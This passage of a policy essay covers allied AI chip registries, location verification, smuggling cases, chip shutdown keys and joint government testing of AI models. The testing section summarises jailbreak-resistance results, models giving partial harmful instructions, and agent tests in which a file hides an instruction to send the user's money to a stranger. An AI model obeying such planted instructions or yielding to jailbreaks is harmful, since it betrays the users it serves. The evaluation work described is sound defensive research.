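At an assumed ten minutes per server, checking 600 servers would take 100 hours, or a little over six working days for two inspectors, plus travel. Checking all 12,500 would take one person about a year. A random sample would be scattered across sites, so an ally with 40 small sites would have to open nearly all of them, while one with two large sites would open only two. Inspectors could also spread the work out by checking 100 servers each quarter, which would give them a 39% chance of finding a gap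 on any one visit and an 87% chance over a year if the chips stayed missing. The labour would cost little compared with the hardware, but letting foreigners into the machine rooms would be a larger burden.

Operators must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the US bill on chip tracking provides for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an operator with warning could move incriminating things elsewhere. This is true of chips that the operator never declared. Warning helps less when declared chips are missing, because the operator would need to bring back the same chips it sold or forge their identifiers.

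A missing chip doesn't prove smuggling. If clerks get 0.5% of entries wrong, a check of 600 chips will turn up about three errors on average, and an honest ally will fail a check that allows no mismatches about 95% of the time. Members would have to agree beforehand how many mismatches are normal, how long the owner has to explain them, and when a bigger audit follows.

### Who keeps the registry

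Asterisk's essay considers a government agency the most plausible keeper, but also mentions an international agency, an industry association and an independent watchdog.

An independent non-profit could start soonest because it needs no treaty. It could publish its records so that researchers and journalists could look for irregularities, but it could not force anyone to report. Manufacturers might help by charging a refundable deposit on each chip and repaying it over several years to whoever is registered as the chip's owner. A 5% deposit on a $30,000 chip would be $1,500, enough to make a data centre keep its registration up to date. But a smuggler who could resell the chip at a large markup would accept losing the deposit.

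National registers require less of an ally, because each government keeps its own list under its own law and sends the others only totals. Belfield suggests that the countries tracking chips also share limited, aggregated information about data centres and large cloud computing jobs, beginning with technical working groups. Totals can reveal a gap of 2,500 chips between one country's exports and another's imports, but not which chips are missing. The other members also have to trust each government's count, even if that government would rather not embarrass a big local firm.

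Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a central registry under an international body, with regular and surprise audits. They accept that the body might have no power over sovereign states. In that case, it would set standards and issue warnings for national regulators to act on. This design produces the best evidence but is also the most intrusive.

A workable middle course is for each ally to keep its full list at home but give the other members a digital fingerprint of every entry, a short code that changes if anyone edits the entry. Joint inspectors pick 600 fingerprints at random, and the ally reveals only those 600 entries and opens only those servers. The other members learn the details of 0.6% of the list, and the ally cannot change the rest after seeing which entries the inspectors picked.

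### The registry in the American defence bill

A fourth design, in which the US Commerce Department keeps a record of chips abroad, is closer to becoming law than the other three. When Belfield wrote in 2024, large compute providers had to notify the US government about big data centres and cloud jobs, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind that requirement in January 2025. The November 2026 licence rule adds a smaller reporting requirement, which covers sales to exempt American-owned buyers.

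The main proposal is the Chip Security Act. The Senate version of May 2025, as published by the U.S. Congress, gave Commerce 180 days to start requiring licence holders to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user. A House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Rehman points out that by then the deadline for a reporting rule had grown to a year. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a further version for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Under it, the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, while the committee's text used "includes".

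The amendment also says that Commerce "may" keep a record of each covered chip sent abroad, with its location and current end-user, and may demand the data from anyone involved in making, selling or distributing the chip. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. That is a fair point, since a registry that began only after a treaty was signed would have to reconstruct years of sales.

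In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the bill and two others on chip exports were set to go into the Senate's defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, had called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. The dispute is mostly about location checks. A registry of owners needs only serial numbers and sales reports, so the industry's objection is a weak argument against one, even if it is right about the harder technology.

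Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the final defence bill.

Allies would notice that Huizenga's text is one-sided. Its requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States, and it gives allied governments no right to see the record. An American company, or its subsidiary abroad, can vouch for its own chips if it certifies that it controls them securely, but a Dutch or Korean company can do so only if the Commerce Secretary decides that it is reliable. The text also requires Commerce to explain how the rules would work in countries with privacy or data-localisation laws, so the drafters evidently expected conflicts. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a US chip registry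 before the 2024 election, predicted substantial pushback from allies if Washington used the foreign direct product rule to make foreign companies report sales to each other.

One possible reward in the text is that Commerce would have to give Congress any recommendations for loosening export controls on countries when the chips they buy have tracking mechanisms. A recommendation would not commit the US to loosening controls, but an ally could at least bargain over it.

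### What an ally gives up and what it gets

| Design | Who holds the full list | What an ally sees of others' chips | Foreign inspectors on its soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent non-profit | The non-profit | Whatever it publishes | Only by consent |
| National registers | Each government | Totals | None |
| International body | The body | Whatever members agree to share | Yes, with surprise visits |
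| US Commerce record | The US government | Nothing guaranteed | Possible |

Companies worry first about commercial secrets. The registry records who bought how many chips and when, so a rival who saw it could work out how large a model a company is preparing to train. Inspectors might also see how the company lays out its machines. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for similar reasons. He proposes limiting inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters. They would only need to confirm that a chip is there and that nobody has tampered with it, which they can do without learning what it is computing.

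Military and intelligence chips are harder to register. A list of sites and chip counts would help an enemy choose targets, and allies spy on each other too. Exempting these sites completely would give governments an obvious place to hide chips. A better rule might let each ally declare one secret total, without locations, and cap it well below the 100,000 or so chips that a training run the size of Grok 4 would take. Factory and customs records would still show how many chips entered the country, so an ally could not hide a much larger number under the exemption. Some governments will refuse even this, and the United States may well be one of them, since the amendment in Congress leaves out all chips on American soil.

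Paperwork costs less, but the burden falls unevenly. Large makers and cloud companies already track their hardware, while a small reseller may have to build a tracking system from scratch. A size threshold helps, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests registering data centres that use more than a megawatt, about 1,000 H100s. A developer could try to avoid registration by splitting its chips among smaller sites, but 100,000 chips would require more than 100 sites, and sales records would still show a single buyer unless it used shell companies.

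In return, an ally gets evidence about its own firms. In November 2026 Singapore could answer Washington's suspicions only by saying that it was a trusted business hub. With a registry and an audit, it could offer statistical evidence. If inspectors checked 600 of 100,000 chips and found every one, a loss of 500 or more would have had at most a 5% chance of escaping them. The audit would not show whether Chinese firms were renting the chips remotely, which is why the registry's rental entries matter.

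An ally that joins can also see what chips others hold, so it could notice a neighbour becoming what Belfield calls a "compute haven", where developers go to avoid safety rules. Members can withhold this information from non-members, and sharing it among themselves requires little disclosure beyond what the registry already demands. It is most useful to governments with strict rules, because they could lose business to a haven. For a country that mostly buys chips and has no such rules, easier licences would probably matter more.

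Allies may also fear, with reason, that a registry built to catch smugglers will later serve other purposes. Al Ramiah and colleagues want the registry as one part of a "pause button" that could halt large training runs, and Convergence Analysis says a registry would make limits on computing power easier to impose, although it restricts nobody by itself. A treaty could forbid members to use the data for anything but tracing missing chips, but governments break such promises, and they would keep whatever they had already learned. An ally that shares only totals and sampled entries would expose much less if that happened, and it could leave without ever having handed over its full list.

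## Tracking where chips are

A registry records where owners say their chips are, and inspectors can visit only a sample of them. Location verification is a technical check that a chip is in or near its declared location, and it could cover every connected chip daily at little cost. Unlike paper records, it raises the fear that a company that can query a chip from abroad might also be able to switch it off.

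### From reply time to distance

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to track a chip's location through a timed exchange over the internet. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the fresh number stops anyone from replaying an old answer. The server also records how long the reply took.

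Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its challenge, the signals spent at most 10 milliseconds travelling there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that limit.

The real distance is usually much shorter. If network equipment and signing take 2 of the 10 milliseconds, and the cable's route is 1.6 times as long as a straight line, the signals covered 800 km of cable each way and the chip is 500 km away. But the server's operator can't tell how much of the time was delay, so they can only safely conclude that the chip is within 1,000 km. Delay makes the search area larger, but the chip is always inside it.

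Replies to several servers narrow down where a chip could be. Suppose the first server is in Singapore and the chip also answers one in Bangkok, about 1,400 km away, within 6 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 1,000 km of Singapore and within 600 km of Bangkok. These two areas overlap only in a strip less than 200 km deep and about 700 km wide, mostly in southern Thailand and the Gulf of Thailand.

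Export officials rarely need that much detail. They mostly want to know that a chip isn't in China, and how easily they can confirm this depends on geography.

| Trusted server in | Rough distance to mainland China or Hainan | Slowest reply that rules China out |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 milliseconds |
| Tokyo | 1,100 km | 11 milliseconds |
| Seoul | 350 km | 3.5 milliseconds |
| Taipei | 170 km | 1.7 milliseconds |

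With the same delay and cable route as before, a chip 100 km from its server would reply in 3.6 milliseconds. That would be fast enough to pass the location check in Singapore or Tokyo but not in Seoul or Taipei. South Korea and Taiwan would need servers much closer to their data centres, which would reveal more about where those data centres are.

Server operators can locate a chip more precisely by comparing its reply time with past measurements from known places and picking the most likely area. This estimate can be wrong, whereas the speed of light sets a firm limit on how far away the chip can be. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

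Even with fast replies, the check has gaps. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that it works only once a chip is installed and online, so it would miss diversion during shipping or storage. An operator can also delay a reply until it no longer shows where the chip is, although a chip that suddenly seems far away is a good reason to send an inspector. The check is also unreliable if someone extracts the chip's secret key or takes over a trusted server.

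### What the smuggling cases show

The estimate that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 is uncertain, but criminal cases have since made large-scale smuggling more plausible. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that the US Justice Department broke up in December 2025, which had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s in about eight months. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips.

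In a second, far bigger case, prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro in March 2026. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying a report by NBC, says they allegedly moved $2.5 billion worth of servers and technology to China. If an eight-chip server costs about $300,000, that would buy roughly 67,000 chips. These are allegations, and newer servers cost more, so the true number may be well below that. Even so, this one scheme may have moved more than half the chips needed for a training run the size of Grok 4.

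The Super Micro case also shows how an inspection can fail. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment describes non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, that stood in for machines already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A replica has no secret key, so it could not have signed a response to an electronic challenge. This is the best argument for adding electronic checks to a registry of serial numbers.

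Prosecutions cover only the schemes that are caught, so they do not show the total amount of smuggling. Other investigations are unfinished, including one into Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that US authorities suspect of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

### What companies have built

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed verifying a chip's location as an unsolved problem. Engineers have since built a basic prototype on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has developed its own version, which estimates location from communication delays between the chip and servers that Nvidia runs.

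Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as an optional service. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud providers that buy AI chips and rent them out. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and that the change will affect partners in Malaysia and Singapore. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool uses server data as well as reply times and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small part of the millions in use, and Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. Still, the requirement makes the industry's claim that tracking is "potentially infeasible" much harder to defend.

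Tracking chips would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would cost under $1 million, and a network of trusted servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about the price of 400 H100s and less than 3% of the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security in fiscal year 2027.

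Researchers disagree about how soon a reliable system could be ready. Avellar and Grunewald think it would take about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years for tracking by timed replies. It also doubts that the firmware protections on chips such as the H100 are secure enough, so some uses may need new chips.

How secure chip tracking needs to be depends largely on who is trying to defeat it. A profit-seeking reseller has far fewer resources than a foreign intelligence service. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that hardware for a treaty should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspection does, since nobody can make tampering impossible. A modest system would help among allies, where the main worry is commercial smuggling, but it would not be strong enough for an agreement with China.

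### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act may not produce any location checks, although it is known as a location-tracking bill. The committee text that Rehman quotes gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" when the act becomes law. Commerce could satisfy this by choosing any one of roughly four kinds of mechanism, including on-site audits and timed replies. Newsroom America also lists company attestations, which are little more than promises.

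That flexibility gives allies something to negotiate over. Japan might prefer timed replies over American auditors, while a country with secret sites might prefer the auditors.

The bill is close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed to enter the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and the final text was due within days. Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi business newspaper, reports that negotiators had made only minor changes. The White House opposed the chip bills in August, according to Semafor, and could still press for amendments before Congress votes on the defence bill.

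The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the Remote Access Security Act would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad. The third bill in the defence package, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking tools.

GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop tracking technology, told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets. They would profit from the bill, so their claim is weak evidence, and the bill includes no commitment to faster approvals.

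### Location, use and shutdown

Allies have good reason to judge a mechanism that checks a chip's location differently from one that reports how the chip is used or one that can stop it. People in this debate confuse the three partly because the same hardware can support them all.

| Mechanism | What it gives whoever runs it | How close it is | Main risk to an ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A rough position for each chip | Software version possible soon | Exposure of secret sites |
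| Usage reporting | Who rents the chips, or how much they compute | Customer lists now; counting on the chip needs research | Exposure of commercial and research plans |
| Remote shutdown | The power to slow or stop chips | Needs research | Loss of computing in a dispute |

Like an inspection, a location check cannot show who is renting a chip. The US rule of November 2026 addresses this by requiring a licence when an overseas data centre supplies Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance (a US measure of chip speed), equal to about 760 H100s. Nvidia has also begun asking neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*).

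Such lists depend on cloud companies reporting honestly. Cheating would be harder if chips securely counted their own operations. H100s already have performance counters, but Nvidia built these for debugging. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counting, and that it would take four more years for enough data centres to have the new chips.

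Most shutdown mechanisms rely on a digital licence, held on the chip, that an authority has to renew. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows sharply, in one proposal to 1% of its normal speed. A design by James Petrie would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which could stop part of it. Ten thousand of these circuits, at about 40,000 transistors each, would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

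The authority can shut down an ally's chips by declining to renew their licences, and a long outage at the authority would have the same effect. With monthly licences, an ally could lose all its licensed computing within a month of a quarrel. Yearly licences would give it time to negotiate or find other hardware, but would also let smugglers use a stolen chip for up to a year.

A location check alone does not let anyone shut down a chip. If Nvidia turned off its servers, the chips would keep running and their owners would lose only the proof of where the chips are. Some proposals remove this protection through "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. An ally that accepts location checks would do well to insist that a failed check lead to questions or an inspection, and never to an automatic shutdown.

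### Who holds the keys

Each chip contains a secret key, and a separate key signs its firmware. Whoever holds the firmware key can change how the chip behaves. A licensing system would add a key for renewing licences. Nvidia currently puts the secret keys into its chips at the factory, signs the firmware and runs the servers that measure location. An ally therefore has to trust Nvidia, and trust the US government not to order Nvidia to exploit this control.

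China, like allies, worries about chip tracking. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed to fit American export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. Days later, its chief security officer wrote that they have no kill switches either, and should not have them.

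The Chinese regulator's questions about the H20 show that a supplier cannot easily prove a chip has no hidden control. They don't show that the H20 had one, because the regulator published no evidence and Beijing also wanted Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips. Friendly governments have the same problem, since they have the chips and the company's word but no independent way to rule out a future firmware update. The June 2026 loss of access to US models made the general worry about dependence more concrete.

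Location data is easier to protect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which the chip contacts a trusted server, possibly without identifying itself, measures the delay itself, and proves only that it is in an allowed area. The ally's partners would learn that a chip is outside China but not which city it is in. The proof is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it, so this version needs a secure processor that current chips lack.

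### Ways to share control

The simplest way to let allies check for hidden functions is to publish the chip's design. Open designs for the security part of a chip already exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, so Dutch or Korean engineers could inspect them themselves. But the factory might not build what was published, so allies would also need to take apart randomly chosen chips and check that the firmware on their machines matches the published code. Publishing the design also doesn't address who holds the signing keys.

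Governments could instead split the keys so that no state can act alone. Suppose five allies each hold a share of the key that renews licences. If all five must sign, any one of them can stop everyone's chips by refusing, which is worse for most allies than trusting Washington. If any three signatures are enough, stopping the chips takes three refusals. A safer rule would keep chips running by default and require four of the five to sign a shutdown order, so an ally that opposed a shutdown would need only one other to block it.

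*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates shared control over training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no agreement on what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. Shared control of shutdown hasn't been designed in detail either. The arrangement would also have to cover the firmware key, since anyone who held it alone could rewrite the rule about the other keys. Nvidia has strong commercial reasons to refuse, because it needs to fix security flaws quickly, without approval from five governments.

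Regional verification authorities are more practical because they can start by verifying location. If Nvidia published the public keys for verifying its chips' signatures and explained how to send the chips a challenge, a European or Southeast Asian body could run its own servers and report only failures to the other allies. Washington could reasonably worry that a regional body would be lenient with local firms. Joint tests on a random sample of chips, with each side timing the replies from its own servers, would address most of that concern.

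Some allies may refuse electronic tracking. As a low-tech substitute, Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An ally would probably prefer to receive the chips at its own office, with American observers. The researchers expect the requests to add little to the swaps data centres already make, since about 0.45% of chips in one study needed replacing each year. That is too optimistic for a country with 100,000 chips. Requesting 600 of them would give a 95% chance of noticing if 500 were missing, but would more than double the usual number of swaps in a year. In a country with a million chips, 600 requests would add little to the usual swaps, though they would reliably reveal only much larger losses.

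## Shared testing of AI models

Registries and location checks can show where a chip is and who owns it, but not what a model trained on it can do. Governments find that out by testing the model. Testers might ask it to break into a practice network or troubleshoot a lab procedure for growing a dangerous virus, then score how far it gets. Most countries in the chip supply chain have no frontier developer, so they rely on other people's tests or on developers' claims. The United States has test results that its allies want, so sharing them looks like a natural reward for joining a chip regime.

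### Four degrees of sharing

Governments can share anywhere from a little of this work to nearly all of it. In the table, the host is the state where the developer is based, which is the United States for most frontier models.

| Degree | What it asks of the host | What it asks of other states |
|---|---|---|
| Common test methods | Run its own tests the agreed way | Train staff to run the same tests |
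| Joint test exercises | Lend staff, and access to a model if it isn't public | Lend staff, translators and some computing power |
| Exchange of results | Reveal what it knows about its own companies' models | Keep the secrets it receives, and offer findings in return |
| Mutual recognition | Let allies check how its testers work | Rely on a foreign test instead of repeating it |

Under mutual recognition, states accept each other's tests. Suppose Japan required a hacking test before anyone could sell a new model there. A test by the American institute would satisfy the Japanese rule, and Japan would not run its own.

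Chemical regulators have worked this way since 1981. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accept safety data from each other's laboratories if the laboratories follow agreed test guidelines and their governments inspect them to an agreed standard. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical. Brazil, India and South Africa, which are not OECD members, have joined the scheme because regulators in the big markets then accept their laboratories' data.

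AI testing doesn't yet have agreed guidelines of that kind or inspected laboratories. Recognizing another country's test also saves work only where a country requires a test. The European Union comes closest to requiring one, because its AI Act obliges developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them. The EU could in principle accept an evaluation by the British or Japanese institute.

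### The network and its three exercises

Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes, public bodies that test AI models and study their risks. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a network of these institutes at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco that November. The membership is a poor match for the chip supply chain, because the Netherlands takes part only through the EU and Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, is not a member.

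The network has published three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | What the testers measured | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School maths, reading, general knowledge | 14 in one test |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Resistance to harmful requests | 10 |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | One closed and one open model, unnamed, in the fraud and data-leak tests | Agents' handling of fraud, private data and hacking tasks | 9 for fraud and data leaks |

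The November 2024 pilot was about testing methods, and its most useful result was a disagreement over one model's score. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the three lead institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems. Singapore's institute scored it at 89.9% and the US institute at 96.4%. When the teams compared code, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

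The reading test had no such bug, and the gap was wider. The American team, which had spent extra time on its prompts and let the model reason step by step, scored it at 82.7 out of 100. Singapore's team scored it at 77.5 and Britain's at 73.3. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80, this one would have needed them in the United States but not in Britain. Reading well isn't dangerous, but scores on a test of how much a model helps with bioweapons could differ in the same way. Under mutual recognition, a developer could then choose to be tested in the country that put the least effort into its prompts.

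*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the February 2025 exercise. The institutes started with 699 English prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Translating these into nine other languages added more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran all the tests, another AI model graded the answers, and native speakers at each institute checked the grades.

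Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay, Mandarin and Cantonese, they sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. The published results come from a single run per language and few reviewers, so small differences between languages are weak evidence. The warnings followed by harmful instructions are better evidence because they appeared in several languages, and a ministry in Nairobi or Kuala Lumpur could act on this finding.

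The July 2025 exercise moved on to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks of private information. Some tasks openly asked for a crime, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools only simulated their effects, which prevented harm outside the test but made it less realistic. Britain led separate tests of hacking ability, which the EU's AI Office helped to run.

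The institutes used each exercise to improve the next. They used one AI grader in February and two in July, when they also asked the human reviewers to record more about each answer. The automated graders still did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which traces each member's role in all three exercises.

The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK government as coordinator. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hosted that meeting and is still a member. In February 2026 its parent agency,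 NIST (2026), said it would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for good measurement science.

The network's main product since then is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide it completed for a meeting in Seoul in July. The guide explains how to choose a ready-made test, draw out a model's best performance, and score different models in the same way. It would have prevented much of the confusion in the pilot. But it leaves out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards), tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a real person do harm, and the interpretation of results, all of which a government worried about bioweapons or loss of control needs. The members plan to turn to agents next, but after 20 months they have agreed on common methods only for the easier tests.

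### Who sees a model before its release

Anyone could download the models named in the exercises, including Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and run the same tests, so members did not learn anything through privileged access.

The companies provide that access, and Adan and colleagues observe that developers generally decide who gets it and in what form. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it joined the British institute in testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch. Those tests are the best example so far of two governments sharing work on unreleased models. They are weaker evidence of what other allies could expect, because Britain has one of the largest institutes and is home to Google DeepMind.

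The form of access matters too. Adan and colleagues measure evaluations against AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators. It calls for at least unrestricted questioning of the model, and ideally a view of its internal workings. It also calls for enough time and computing power, and for evaluators to be free to choose their methods and how they present their results. A government that gets a week of questions through an ordinary customer account has much weaker access.

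Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market to evaluate it. This makes it easier for the Netherlands to decline a chip agreement, since the EU can examine American models either way. But the power mainly covers models that companies have already put on sale.

Companies also run powerful models that they have not released. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far stronger than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, November 2026). A rule that only requires testing before release would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

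### The September call and the Paris Declaration

Much of the recent pressure for testing comes from countries with few AI models of their own to test. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by national leaders and ministers and the president of the European Commission. By the next day it had signatories from 21 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the Netherlands.

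The signatories ask companies for safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes agreed ability thresholds. They leave open whether it would have inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

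The call is not binding. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed when it came out, so it lacked nearly all the governments with the most influence over leading developers. For most of the signatories, mandatory testing would mainly burden foreign companies. Their support shows that they want the results, but not what they would give up to get them.

France, Japan and the United Kingdom did sign a softer text seven weeks later, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The version on the Dutch government's website lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them, but they did not repeat the demand for mandatory tests before release. The developers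 promised to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives the American and British institutes access could keep that promise without admitting anyone else.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power. South Korea, a major chip supplier, was not among the first signatories of the September call or on the Paris list.

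Neither text commits a government to accept another government's tests. The Paris text comes closest, since its signatories promised to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A Dutch or Japanese regulator could use that wording to recognise a foreign standard, but nothing obliges it to.

### How strong an incentive test results are

In the earlier example of five allies, each would join a chip regime only for a members-only reward worth more than 3. Published test results give a country no reason to join, however useful they are, because it can read the network's reports and will be able to use the Paris repository without joining.

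Early warnings could reward membership, because a host can send them to some governments and not others. If testers find that an unreleased model can break into a common type of banking software, members that hear about it 30 days before launch can tell their banks to patch. Other countries find out on launch day, at the same time as criminals. A member that leaves will miss the warning about the next model, so early warnings are better at keeping countries in than a one-time benefit such as help with one data centre.

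A warning's value to an ally depends on how the ally can use it and what it gives up in return. Singapore, a financial centre with no frontier developer, might value it highly, and registering chips would be a fairly small burden. The Netherlands would give up sales of chipmaking machines that cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and it already has some access through the EU. Test results could persuade a country that mostly buys chips to join, but probably not one that controls a chokepoint in the chip supply chain.

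The network's membership provides little evidence about this. Ten members joined voluntarily, but joining took only some staff time, and no one asked them to restrict exports or open data centres to inspectors.

Some members also haven't gained the ability to test models themselves. According to Adan and colleagues, eight of the ten ran a model in at least one exercise, and Canada and Kenya have no documented runs. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the July 2025 exercise, which brought local scams into the test, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Still, a state that can only supply questions has to trust whoever runs the test, which is a problem for some allies. When the Dutch government presented its international AI strategy in July 2026, it described Europe's dependence on a few non-European providers as a security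 risk. Receiving American test results would add to that dependence unless Dutch or European testers could check them.

#### Duplicated effort

If five allies each required a three-week test and ran them one after another, a developer would wait 15 weeks to release a model in all five countries. With mutual recognition, it would wait three. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to support mutual recognition, but only where tests are compulsory, since a company can decline to repeat a voluntary one.

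Some repeated testing is worthwhile. The institutes found the error in Singapore's maths score only because three teams had run the same test. If each institute has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that two institutes both miss it is 4%, and the chance that three all miss it is 0.8%. A fourth and fifth would add very little, so two or three institutes could test each important model on behalf of the rest. But institutes that use the same questions and the same AI grader will tend to miss the same things, so each should run some tests of its own design.

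#### Secrecy about dangerous abilities

Hosts are least willing to share the results that allies would value most, because a report on how a model broke into a bank's software also shows others how to do it. In its founding mission statement, the network promised only to share relevant research results "as appropriate". UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a post in which Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would still withhold test questions on weapons and hacking, and details of jailbreaks. Leaked questions would also make the tests less reliable, because developers may train on them, and the next model would then score well without being any more capable.

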